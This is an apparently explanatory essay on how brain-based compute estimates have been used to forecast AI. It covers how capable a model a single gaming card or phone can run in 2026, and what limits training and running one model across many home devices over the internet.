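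Kurzweil's date for brain-level hardware was too early. The RTX 5090, which went on sale five years after that date, reaches only about a twenty-fourth of his figure at 8 bits and costs well over $1,000. His simulation date was also too early, since no simulation yet reproduces what a person does.

Kurzweil's 2029 deadline has not passed. He always said that hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and he expected the software to come from studying the brain with scanners whose resolution was doubling every year. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that he never converted this progress into a timeline or compared it with progress in hardware, so he gave no reason to think the software would be ready in time. Language models have since learned to converse from enormous amounts of text, with hardly any help from brain scans, so if a computer passes his test by 2029, he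 will have been right about the date largely for the wrong reason.

AI Impacts finds a different gap in Kurzweil's most famous forecast, a "singularity" in 2045, when technology would begin to transform human abilities. He chose that date because the computing power people produced each year would by then be a billion times that of all human brains. By his own figures, a year's production would equal all human brains in the early 2030s, and AI Impacts sees no clear reason why the singularity should wait until it is a billion times greater.

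### A lifetime of learning

A computer fast enough to run an adult mind still has to learn what an adult knows. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that Moravec's forecast failed because he ignored training, according to *Bio Anchors*, a wiki page that reproduces parts of an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. The criticism is slightly unfair, because Moravec expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own. But he based his dates on the price of the computer needed to run the mind and did not account for the one needed to train it.

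A simple estimate of the brain's own training multiplies its speed, taken as 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, by the time it takes to grow up:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years) = 10²⁴ FLOP

The lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP is about three times the training total for GPT-3 and 40 per cent more than the total for Llama 3 8B. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large training runs, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in 2025, which is 500 times the lifetime figure. The ratio would be 50,000 if the brain performs 10¹³ FLOP/s and 5 if it performs 10¹⁷. Grok 4 therefore took more computation than a human upbringing anywhere in Carlsmith's range. An RTX 5090 running at its 8-bit peak would need 38 years to match the lifetime figure and about 19,000 years to match Grok 4's training.

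If only the amount of computation mattered, a model trained with 500 lifetimes' worth should be able to learn anything a person can. It can't, and the most natural explanation is that current methods learn less from each operation than the brain does. But Grok 4 also read far more than anyone could in 32 years, and some of its computation went into knowledge that no single person has. One lifetime of computation is also too low a figure for rare skills. Many children study the board game Go intensively for each one who becomes a world champion, whereas a company that has trained one champion program can copy it.

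### Whether evolution was part of the brain's training

Some people argue that the brain's training began long before birth, because evolution shaped it over hundreds of millions of years. A newborn's brain may therefore be more like an already trained model that only needs adjusting. If so, the computation used to train Grok 4 would be tiny compared with the computation used to train the brain.

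The size of the genome counts against the strongest version of this view. Moravec pointed out that an insect's genome, at a few hundred million bits, is large enough to specify the connections of its hundred thousand neurons. Humans have roughly a million times as many neurons, but their genome holds only a few billion bits. Human synapses could hold around 100,000 times as much information as that, so evolution cannot have passed on a full set of trained synapses the way a company copies a model's parameters.

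Evolution could still have passed on the brain's layout, some instincts and the rules by which synapses change. In that role, it looks more like the research that produces a training method than like training. The disagreement is then about how hard that research would be to repeat. Byrnes thinks a small team of programmers could find the necessary settings with some trial and error. Others think the brain's way of learning contains so much finely tuned machinery that it is like the product of training over millions of lifetimes. Yudkowsky places the right comparison between evolution and a child's learning, because evolution found good designs by blind chance, while a child learns from experience with a mind that is already intelligent.

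### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, forecast when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Since nobody knew how much computation the training would take, she estimated it using several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. Epoch AI counts six, three of which are based on a neural network with about the brain's processing power. The table gives approximate middle values for the methods of 2020.

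| Anchor | What training would have to match | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation one brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network that gets feedback quickly | 10³¹ |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
| Evolution | The computation of all animals' brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

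The lifetime anchor is far above 10²⁴ FLOP largely because Cotra assumed that human designs were much less efficient than the brain. Most accounts of her report give the evolution figure used here, though *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, puts it at 10⁴⁵. Even the evolution anchor may not be a safe upper limit, because it includes only what happened inside brains. Repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating the animals' environment.

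The three neural-network anchors differ in their horizon, which is how much experience the system needs before it can tell whether a small change to its parameters helped:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per trial × number of trials

A language model immediately gets feedback on its guess at the next word, but a system learning to run a company might wait months to find out whether a decision was good. Lengthening each trial from a second to a week multiplies the requirement by about 600,000.

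Cotra combined the anchors in a weighted average and left a 10 per cent chance that they were all too low. She then projected how fast spending on AI would grow, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how fast researchers would find methods that need less computing. This gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI. In 2022 she moved the median to about 2040, with a 15 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030.

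According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's largest error was in estimating how quickly training methods would improve, which had nothing to do with the brain. She expected better methods to make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but the real figure was about 200 per cent. Her estimates of spending and prices were nearly right. Her main evidence on efficiency was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She suspected that progress on such a narrow task would be faster than progress towards transformative AI, so she assumed a slower rate. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and image classification was an easy one. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on the efficiency estimate than on any other part of her model.

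Small differences in annual growth have large effects when the required increase is this great. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective computation, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the methods, would grow 3.6-fold each year. Estimates from 2025 put the growth at 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase takes almost 22 years at the first rate and less than 12 at the second. Tom Davidson's later version of the model gave a date of 2043. When John Crox put the newer figures into it, the date moved to 2030.

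### Whether the brain is the right yardstick

Yudkowsky thought that better numbers would not make this kind of forecast reliable. He argued that brains and machines use computation in different ways, so knowing how much one uses is little help in estimating how much the other needs. He also expected researchers to discover a new approach to AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. A forecaster in 1900 could not have extrapolated the efficiency of earlier machines to predict when the aeroplane would arrive, because nobody yet knew how to build one.

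Cotra's estimate of AI's efficiency makes his first objection more convincing. She had to guess, and assumed AI was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relays a reader's complaint that her evidence came from comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons would have produced almost the same factor twenty years earlier or later, however good AI methods were at the time.

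Alexander defended her on the second objection. As of early 2026, he saw no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky expected, and AI had improved fairly predictably as companies used more effective computation. He also found that the model's dates barely changed if he dropped the stranger anchors and kept only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made a more modest defence on his blog Cold Takes, with two claims that don't require the whole model to be right. He pointed out that AI models would soon be comparable in size to the human brain for the first time, and that training runs near the top of Cotra's range would probably become affordable this century.

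Alexander's evidence supports Cotra's assumption that progress would follow computation, but it doesn't show that the brain is a good guide to how much computation is needed. Nobody can yet say which anchor was closest, because transformative AI has not arrived, and Alexander admits that the model's success so far may be luck. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, although no new approach was needed, because existing methods improved faster than Cotra expected. Her model gave less than a 10 per cent chance that transformative AI would arrive as early as many forecasters now think most likely.

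### Twenty years of childhood for each year of work

Byrnes points out that brains and AI systems also differ in how much computation training takes compared with a year of work. It takes about 20 years to raise a competent engineer, so the ratio for a brain is about 20. He contrasts this with Karnofsky's estimate that the ratio for a human-level AI might be several hundred million. If so, a company that had just trained such a system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year.

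A present-day model falls between the two. Each token takes about three times as many operations in training as in use, whatever the model's size, so:

training ÷ one year's use = 3 × training tokens ÷ tokens processed in a year

Training Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens took about 140,000 times as much computation as running one copy for a year at ten tokens per second, which is about three times as fast as a person speaks. The ratio would be lower for a model trained on less text, regardless of its size.

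Byrnes has no firm explanation for the difference, beyond the fact that brains and language models learn differently. The researcher Carl Shulman has suggested that people die before their brains get enough experience. Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how best to train language models, found that a model should learn from roughly 20 tokens per parameter. If we count each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses as a parameter and assume the brain takes in ten tokens per second, it would need about six million years of experience to reach that ratio. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the difference. He does not believe the brain's memory is large enough for the comparison, and people often stop improving at a skill long before they run out of time.

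The number of small devices needed to train a human-level AI depends heavily on the ratio. Byrnes believes that one gaming computer could probably run such an AI. If he is right, and if training takes only 20 times as much computation as a year's use, then twenty of these computers could train one in a year, provided that they could share the work efficiently. At Karnofsky's ratio, training would take several hundred million computers. Byrnes adds that the training requirement may matter less than it seems, because someone only has to train the system once. If its parameters leaked, other people could run and adapt it on far less hardware.

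### What forecasters rely on in 2026

Many forecasters now extrapolate from what AI systems can do, using measurements by METR, an organisation that tests them. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and a model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in expert time, that it completes half the time. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that this horizon doubled about every three and a half months in 2025, then jumped again in early 2026, although the latest measurement was unreliable. It also gives weight to demonstrations in which AI systems completed very large programming tasks, though only ones that are easy to check, which excludes much of what people do. Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the software forecasts she had made in January already felt much too conservative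 a month later. Some forecasts still rely on estimates of computation. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective computation it would take to automate an AI company's programming, whereas Cotra had based her estimate of the computation required on the brain.

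## How capable a system can one small device run?

Forecasters now judge AI systems mostly by what they can do, and people can test models small enough for a phone or a home computer the same way. In late 2026, the best model that fits on one gaming graphics card scores about as well as the best models of any size did several months earlier, while phone models remain far behind. Byrnes thinks one gaming computer could eventually run an AI as capable as a person.

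### What limits a model on a phone

The parameters have to fit in the device's memory, and to write each token the device has to read every parameter that the model uses for it. A model with 4 billion parameters of 4 bits each occupies 2 gigabytes. If a phone reads 50 gigabytes per second, its top speed is:

50 GB per second ÷ 2 GB per token = 25 tokens per second

That is about seven times as fast as a person speaks. Running at this speed takes only about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per second, 1/500 of the best phone chip's peak. A faster AI processor would speed up only the reading of long prompts, because the phone can process many prompt tokens each time it fetches a parameter.

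The model also needs memory for its cache, the intermediate results it keeps for every token so far. Epoch AI estimated that a cache covering 8,000 tokens takes about 7 gigabytes and other software about 2. On gaming cards, that leaves room for about 27 billion 4-bit parameters with the 24-gigabyte RTX 4090 and 40 billion with the 32-gigabyte RTX 5090. A model that works through a problem in 20,000 tokens may need a 16-gigabyte cache, which reduces the RTX 5090's limit to about 25 billion parameters.

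A phone also has to save power. Running a model at about 5 watts would drain a typical 19-watt-hour battery in less than four hours. The heat escapes only through the case, and the chip slows down if it gets too hot, so the phone may not maintain its initial speed. A home computer has fans and mains electricity, so memory and bandwidth usually limit it first.

### How developers shrink models

Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits. Developers usually train models with 16 bits per parameter. Four bits allow only sixteen different values, so the program divides the parameters into small blocks and stores a scale factor for each block, which sets how far apart the values are. With the scale factors included, a 4-bit parameter takes up about 0.54 bytes on average. Llama 3 8B could produce about three tokens per second from phone memory at 16 bits and nearly twelve at 4 bits. The rounding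 errors usually do little harm at 4 bits, but Epoch AI warns that more extreme quantization tends to reduce quality significantly.

Distillation means training a small model on a large one's outputs. The small model can learn from text the large one generated, including its step-by-step reasoning, or from the probabilities the large one assigned to each possible next token. The probabilities contain more information because they also show which other tokens were nearly as likely.

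In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its large R1 model into a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's own version scored 47 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, while DeepSeek's scored 62 per cent. Four months later an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scored 61 per cent, though it was built on a newer Qwen model. Distillation relies on a large model that someone has already trained, so it can put abilities on a small device that could not have been trained there.

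A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the device reads less data per token. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory for the model to run quickly. Intelligibberish (2026), a small website that compares models for home use, lists 30 to 40 tokens per second on an RTX 4090 for Qwen 3.6 27B, which uses all its parameters for each token. It lists 100 to 120 for a version with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active.

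Three models from one developer, the Institute of Foundation Models, show how much the extra memory helps. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines many test results into a Progress Index, on which the developer's 3.7-billion-parameter model scores 242 and its 7-billion-parameter model scores 263. A third model, which has 36 billion parameters but activates only 4 billion per token, scores 281. It reads about as much data per token as the smallest model but needs almost ten times the memory. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, which has fewer parameters in total but uses all of them for each token, scores 303.

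### The best small models in late 2026

In November 2026, Nanbeige4.3-33B scored 306 on the same index, slightly ahead of Qwen3.8 27B, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*. Nanbeige4.3-33B needs an RTX 5090, while the Qwen model just fits on an RTX 4090. Among models small enough for an ordinary phone, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)* ranks the 3.7-billion-parameter model first, followed by MiniCPM5-2B at 221 and LFM3-1.7B at 216.

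These lists leave out the frontier models. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index covers both small and frontier models, but the company keeps replacing the tests with harder ones, so scores from different versions are not comparable. The April scores come from *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The small model's summer score comes from *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026), and the frontier's from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). In September, Artificial Analysis tested the phone-sized model on version 4.2 (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and the frontier models on version 4.3, so the last row is only a rough comparison.

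| 2026 | Small model | Device | Score | Frontier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Qwen3.5 27B | Gaming card | 42 | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 |
| Summer | Qwen3.8 27B | Gaming card | 52 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 |
| September | MiniCPM5-2B | Phone | 15 | Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra | 53 |

Willison, a programmer who runs Qwen3.8 27B on his laptop, notes that it scored only one point below two models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* lists the model's score as 20 on version 5.0.2 of the index, which has harder tests.

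It reaches that score of 20 by writing out long reasoning before it answers, and scores 10 with reasoning switched off. At the highest reasoning setting, it takes 28.8 minutes per task on cloud hardware at 64 tokens per second, which implies about 110,000 tokens. An RTX 4090 producing 35 tokens per second would need about 53 minutes. A phone with 24 gigabytes of memory might just hold the model, but it could produce fewer than six tokens per second, so one task would take more than five hours, longer than the battery would last.

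Small models are weakest at remembering facts. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, deducts points for wrong answers, so scores can be negative. Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 in April, whereas GPT-5 scored −10 at the setting where it matched Qwen3.5 27B on the overall index. The larger Qwen3.5 model, with 397 billion parameters, scored −30. Artificial Analysis concluded that longer reasoning cannot close this gap, which makes sense because a model cannot deduce facts such as a person's date of birth.

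Phone-sized models also do much better on some tests than on others. Qwen3 4B, a model from 2025, answers 66.7 per cent of GPQA Diamond correctly, according to Design for Online's *Qwen3 4B 2507 (Reasoning)* (2026). GPT-4o, a frontier model in May 2024, got 49 per cent, and GPT-5 got 85 per cent in August 2025. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of much harder questions, Qwen3 4B gets 5.9 per cent, while GPT-5 gets 18 per cent even at a low reasoning setting. The investor Tunguz wrote that Google's Gemma 4 E4B runs on a phone and matches GPT-4o, 23 months after GPT-4o's release. He based the comparison on a test of short programming exercises, which is probably too narrow to show that the two models are equally useful.

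### How far consumer hardware lags behind the frontier

In August 2025 Epoch AI measured how long it takes for frontier performance to reach a single gaming card. It fitted one trend line to the best scores of models that fit on such a card and another to the best scores of any model, then calculated the average time between the lines:

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
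| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (people choose between two answers) | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the Korean company LG, scored 74 per cent on GPQA Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 per cent seven months earlier.

Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The 12.4-month lag measured from people's own preferences fits that warning. The other three results are not fully independent, because the Intelligence Index included both of the other tests. Epoch AI also assumed short texts of 8,000 tokens, and a home user who needs long reasoning has to choose a smaller model. But it left out models that keep some of their parameters in the computer's slower main memory, and including them might shorten the lag a little.

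The lag seems to have been similar in 2026. yaroslavvb's figures imply that GPT-5.4 reached 51 on the Intelligence Index around March, and Qwen3.8 27B reached 52 about five months later, in August. That is one model on one index, so it is weaker evidence than Epoch AI's trend lines. In May 2026, Epoch AI also put the average lag at four months for downloadable models of any size, most of which are far too big for a home computer.

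### Byrnes's gaming computer

In January 2023 Byrnes gave a 75 per cent chance that one high-end gaming computer with an RTX 4090 could run a human-level AI at human speed. He gave an 85 per cent chance that a high-end gaming computer on sale in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster. He meant an AI as good at science as von Neumann, and assumed that the right algorithm had been widely known for about three years. He writes in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that he cares about this partly because governments could monitor a few huge data centres much more easily than millions of gaming computers.

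His argument has four premises:

- A well-designed AI needs no more computation than the brain.
- The brain needs at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the card performs 8.3 × 10¹³.
- The knowledge in a brain fits into about 10 gigabytes.
- The card reads about 1,000 gigabytes per second, so it could go through all of that knowledge a hundred times per second, which is probably often enough for thinking at human speed.

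An example from Christiano supports the first premise. A network that plays chess better than any person is much smaller than an insect's brain. Byrnes thinks such a network needs fewer than 50 million parameters, and a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. Engineers designed the network for chess, whereas evolution did not design brains for chess or science. But Christiano says it is unclear how much better suited the human brain is to science than to chess.

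The third premise is now weaker, because Byrnes's revised figure of 100 gigabytes is four times the memory of an RTX 4090. He nevertheless kept his probabilities the same. He could answer that most of a person's memories are idle at any moment, so the computer could keep them in main memory or on a drive and fetch them when needed. Home users already run models too large for their graphics cards this way, though more slowly.

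Byrnes also lists the ways he thinks he is most likely to be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. The first is that researchers will fail to find some computation-saving principle that the brain uses, followed by problems nobody has thought of and the possibility that he should have counted synapses after all. He also considers it possible, though unlikely, that people will find an algorithm that works without noticing that only a tiny part of it is needed. Something similar happened with attention, the method language models use to relate words to each other. Researchers had combined it with many other components before they discovered that it worked well without them.

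Byrnes's last doubt comes from Cannell's argument that training such an AI would take about 1,000 graphics chips because of its memory needs. An engineer who works on chips for running AI models estimated that running one would take almost the same number. He assumed 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and one byte per connection, or 68 terabytes. By his calculation, 17 H100s would be fast enough at peak speed, but holding the connections would take about 960 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At $25,000 each, the chips would cost $24 million, which he thought AI companies could easily afford.

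Byrnes replied that a program would probably not need a simulated neuron for every real one. For example, the cortex groups about a hundred neurons into a minicolumn, and his best guess is that a programmer could write code for whatever a minicolumn does without simulating its neurons. He told another commenter that counting synapses probably overestimates the brain's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000, partly because in one model of the cortex ten neighbouring synapses form one working connection, though he admits he is hazy about the details. A reduction of that size would bring the engineer's 68 terabytes down to between 68 and 680 gigabytes, which is still too much for one RTX 4090.

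### What current small models show about the claim

The RTX 4090 has not changed since Byrnes wrote, but the models that fit on it have improved enormously. The first four scores below come from Epoch AI's data and the last from Artificial Analysis:

| Date | Model that fits on an RTX 4090 | Parameters | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 18% |
| June 2024 | Gemma 2 27B | 27 billion | 36% |
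| December 2024 | Phi-4 | 15 billion | 57.5% |
| April 2025 | Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 15 billion | 68.9% |
| By April 2026 | Qwen3.5 27B | 27 billion | 86% |

Random guessing would score 25 per cent. GPT-4 scored 31 per cent in June 2023, and by Epoch AI's figures it had 1.8 trillion parameters, 67 times as many as Qwen3.5 27B. Anyone who judged the card by the best model it could run in 2023 would have badly underestimated it. This supports Byrnes's view that software had much more room to improve than the size of models at the time suggested.

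Small models' poor memory for facts does little to weaken Byrnes's claim. Even von Neumann knew only a small fraction of what these tests cover, and a scientist can look facts up. But a test with four possible answers per question is also a poor measure of the ability to work out something new, which matters more to him.

Larger models have not reached his standard either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organization gave six models some of its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the two highest scorers on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Nobody yet has the algorithm that Byrnes's claim assumes, so testing small models cannot settle whether it would fit on one card.

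His 75 per cent looks too high, mainly because his own estimate of the memory needed rose tenfold within a year and a half. If 100 gigabytes is right and all of it has to be in fast memory, the AI would need five RTX 4090s. If the AI has to store 4.7 bits for every synapse in the brain, it would need about 2,500 of them working as one machine.

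## What stops many small devices from working as one computer?

The 2,500 RTX 4090s, enough to store the brain's synapses, could together perform about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, twice the top of Carlsmith's range. But that total only matters if the cards can share one task, which requires them to exchange results.

Some tasks need almost no communication between devices. In volunteer computing, people lend their computers' idle time to a scientific project, which can often give each computer a separate job. MLC@Home, for example, used volunteers' computers to train many small, independent neural networks. Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* that participants in such a project never need to communicate directly. Training a single model together takes far more communication, and if a computer is lost, the organisers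 can't simply restart its part of the work.

### Data-centre links and home internet

The bandwidths and delays inside data centres come from Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, and the home upload speed comes from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

| Link | Bandwidth | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Between chips in one server | hundreds of gigabytes per second | a few microseconds |
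| Between servers in a data centre | tens of gigabytes per second | a few microseconds |
| Home internet, uploading | 7.5 megabytes (60 megabits) per second | tens to hundreds of milliseconds |

Moving the 16 gigabytes of parameters in Llama 3 8B from one chip to another would take a twentieth of a second at 300 gigabytes per second, while uploading them from a home would take 36 minutes.

Internet companies can increase bandwidth by laying more cable, but they can't reduce delay below a certain point. Light takes about 28 milliseconds to travel the 5,600 kilometres from London to New York through optical fibre, and a reply takes just as long to come back.

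### Five thousand years to train one model

The simplest way to train a model on many machines is data parallelism. Each machine has a full copy of the model and uses its share of the training examples to compute changes to the parameters, called gradients. The machines average their gradients and all make the same update, so their copies stay identical.

Epoch AI worked out how long this would take over home internet for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters:

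time per update = 2 × 671 × 10⁹ parameters × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10⁶ bits per second) ≈ 716,000 seconds ≈ 8 days

The 2 allows for traffic in both directions, because each machine has to send its gradients and receive the average. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, in batches of 63 million:

number of updates = 14.8 × 10¹² ÷ (63 × 10⁶) ≈ 235,000

235,000 updates × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

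Faster processors would not help, because all of this time is spent on communication. More participants would not help either, because each would still have to exchange a gradient for every parameter. The calculation also assumes that each computer can hold a full copy of the model in memory. At 32 bits, that copy takes up 2.7 terabytes, which is more than any ordinary home computer could hold. If each update had to take less than ten minutes, people could train a model with at most about 600 million parameters this way.

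Nobody would train a large model this way, because researchers have found ways to exchange much less data, much less often. Epoch AI doubts that bandwidth will limit the size of training runs over the internet any time soon.

### One model on 84 phones

Running a trained model takes much less communication than training one, because the parameters no longer change. At 4 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 336 gigabytes, not counting the scale factors. If each phone provides 4 gigabytes, 84 phones can hold it.

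Suppose each phone holds one section of the model and passes its result to the next phone. This arrangement is called pipeline parallelism. The first phone can't start on a new token until the last phone has finished the previous one, because each token depends on those before it. If every message takes 50 milliseconds to arrive:

84 × 0.05 seconds = 4.2 seconds per token

A person speaks about fifteen times as fast as the phones would write. Qwen3.8 27B writes about 110,000 tokens for one difficult task, which would take the phones more than five days.

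When a chain of machines runs a model as large as GPT-3, each machine sends the next a message of only 24 kilobytes per token, according to *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023). Uploading that at 60 megabits per second takes about 3 milliseconds. Nearly all the time is waiting for messages to arrive, so extra phones would make the chain slower. Fourteen home computers that each lent 24 gigabytes could hold the same model and produce a token every 0.7 seconds.

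### Measured speeds

Borzunov and colleagues built Petals, a system that runs large models on volunteers' computers. They used it to run BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on 14 servers in Europe and North America owned by individuals and university laboratories. The network produced 0.83 tokens per second, compared with 2.46 for one server with three A100 data-centre chips. Sharing computers was still much faster than working alone, because someone with a single graphics card had to keep the model in main memory and load it piece by piece for every token, which gave 0.18 tokens per second at best.

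The researchers also tested bandwidth and delay separately, using three servers with one A100 each. Cutting the bandwidth from 1,000 to 100 megabits per second only reduced the speed from 1.71 to 1.66 tokens per second. With bandwidth still at 100 megabits, raising the round-trip delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100 reduced the speed to 1.23. The longer delay added 0.21 seconds per token, about what four messages of 50 milliseconds each would add: one from the user to the first server, two between servers and one back to the user.

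Longer chains slowed down more than this sum predicts. With ten servers and ten people using them at once, the same increase in delay cut each person's speed from 1.05 to 0.34 tokens per second. That adds 2 seconds per token, although eleven messages of 50 milliseconds would add only about half a second. So the estimate of 4.2 seconds per token for 84 phones is probably too low.

### Fewer hops and more users

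Each phone in the chain would be idle most of the time, so it could also work on other people's requests. If 84 people used the chain at once, it could produce 20 tokens per second in total, but each person would still wait 4.2 seconds for every token.

Berenbaum and Venkatachalam (2026), in *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets*, measured this effect on a small scale. They split an 8-billion-parameter model between two personal computers and served two users at a combined 1.79 times the speed of the unsplit model serving one. Each user therefore got about 90 per cent of the speed they would have had alone on the unsplit model. Each computer could run a model this small in full, so splitting is mainly useful for models too large for one computer.

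Serving many requests together makes the messages larger, so bandwidth matters again. In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) split a 30-billion-parameter model between three machines, each with an RTX 5090, and gave it 32 requests at a time. Each machine sent 416 kilobytes to the next for every token. Inside a data centre, this took 10 milliseconds, or 18 per cent of the running time. With the machines in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, it took 58 milliseconds, or 57 per cent.

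Chen and colleagues then built a system called BloomBee to reduce this cost. They tested it with links of only 20 megabits per second, where three changes helped:

- Splitting the 32 requests into two groups, so that a machine could send the results for one group while it worked on the other, raised the speed by 39.5 per cent.
- Adding lossless compression, which shrinks the messages without changing their contents, brought the total gain to 76 per cent.
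- In a separate test, moving the models' caches into main memory made room for the whole model on two graphics cards instead of three. With one machine fewer in the chain, the speed rose by 21.6 per cent.

BloomBee reached 67 tokens per second in total, 1.76 times as many as Petals. Each request received about two tokens per second. The researchers imitated slow internet links by limiting the bandwidth inside one cluster, so real internet delays would probably make BloomBee slower.

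Speculative decoding can reduce the number of trips along the chain. A small model on the user's own device guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. If the large model accepts four tokens per pass on average, the 84 phones need only a quarter as many trips. But every guess adds to the data the phones send. With 32 requests at a time, Chen and colleagues found that speculative decoding was the best choice only on their 45-gigabit cluster network, and BloomBee switches it off on slow links. A single user's guesses would take up far less bandwidth, so the method might work better for one person using a long chain of phones.

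Handling many requests at once helps with work such as summarising thousands of documents, where each request is independent. It does not speed up an AI that must finish one step of an argument before starting the next. To go faster, that AI would need a shorter chain of devices or good guesses about what comes next.

### Slow devices and devices that leave

A chain of devices can go no faster than its slowest section, and training has the same problem if every device must finish an update before any can start the next. Diskin and colleagues report that in training systems designed for similar machines, one participant with a slow connection can reduce the speed by orders of magnitude. A network can give faster machines more work, but sometimes it works better without a particular device. BloomBee skips machines whose connection or processor is too slow to justify an extra hop.

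The company Pluralis Research used Agora to train an 8.6-billion-parameter model over the internet in May and June 2026. Each contributor needed at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, 80 gigabytes of main memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second, with a delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. These requirements exclude phones and most gaming computers. The median contributor's machine had 504 gigabytes of main memory, which suggests that many of the machines were servers or professional workstations, even though just over half had gaming graphics cards.

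Devices can also drop out without warning. If each of the 84 phones has a 1 per cent chance of dropping out in any given hour, the chance that all 84 stay connected for the hour is 0.99⁸⁴, or 43 per cent. Over the five-day task, the network would have to replace about a hundred phones.

When a phone leaves the network, its part of the cache is lost, and starting again from the beginning is impractical for long texts. Borzunov and colleagues tested this by generating 1,024 tokens with a small model split into four sections. When one message in a thousand failed, restarting reduced the speed from 15.5 to 0.48 tokens per second. When one in a hundred failed, the program did not finish within an hour. Their own method stores a copy of everything sent to each section on the user's computer, so a replacement device can rebuild the lost cache. It generated 7.8 tokens per second at the lower failure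 rate and 2.2 at the higher one. This only works if other devices already hold the missing section, so the network needs more than the minimum of 84 phones.

Training has the same problem. In experiments with several hundred volunteers, Diskin and colleagues found that at least one participant had network trouble during most updates. If averaging had required every participant to succeed, it would have failed more often than it worked. The researchers therefore had participants average their gradients in small groups that kept changing, so that one failure affected only a few others.

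Data-centre chips fail too. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. But the owner of a data centre can swap in an identical spare and resume from a saved copy. Agora allowed about 60 contributors at a time and recorded 607 departures in roughly five weeks. On a given day, a contributor's machine was therefore about 600 times as likely to drop out as one of Meta's chips was to cause an interruption.

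### Dishonest participants

A stranger who contributes a computer may deliberately send back wrong results. In training, false gradients can damage the model or teach it something harmful, and the other participants may not notice. When people run a finished model together, a dishonest participant can change the answers. Borzunov and colleagues also mention privacy as a concern, because strangers' computers process the user's data.

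Agora deals with this mostly by controlling who may join. A central service run by Pluralis checks that each newcomer uses an unmodified copy of the software, then issues a short-lived signed credential. Participants check each other's credentials directly, and Pluralis can remove a participant by refusing to renew their credential. Only Pluralis's machines average the parameters, mainly because they have reliable connections.

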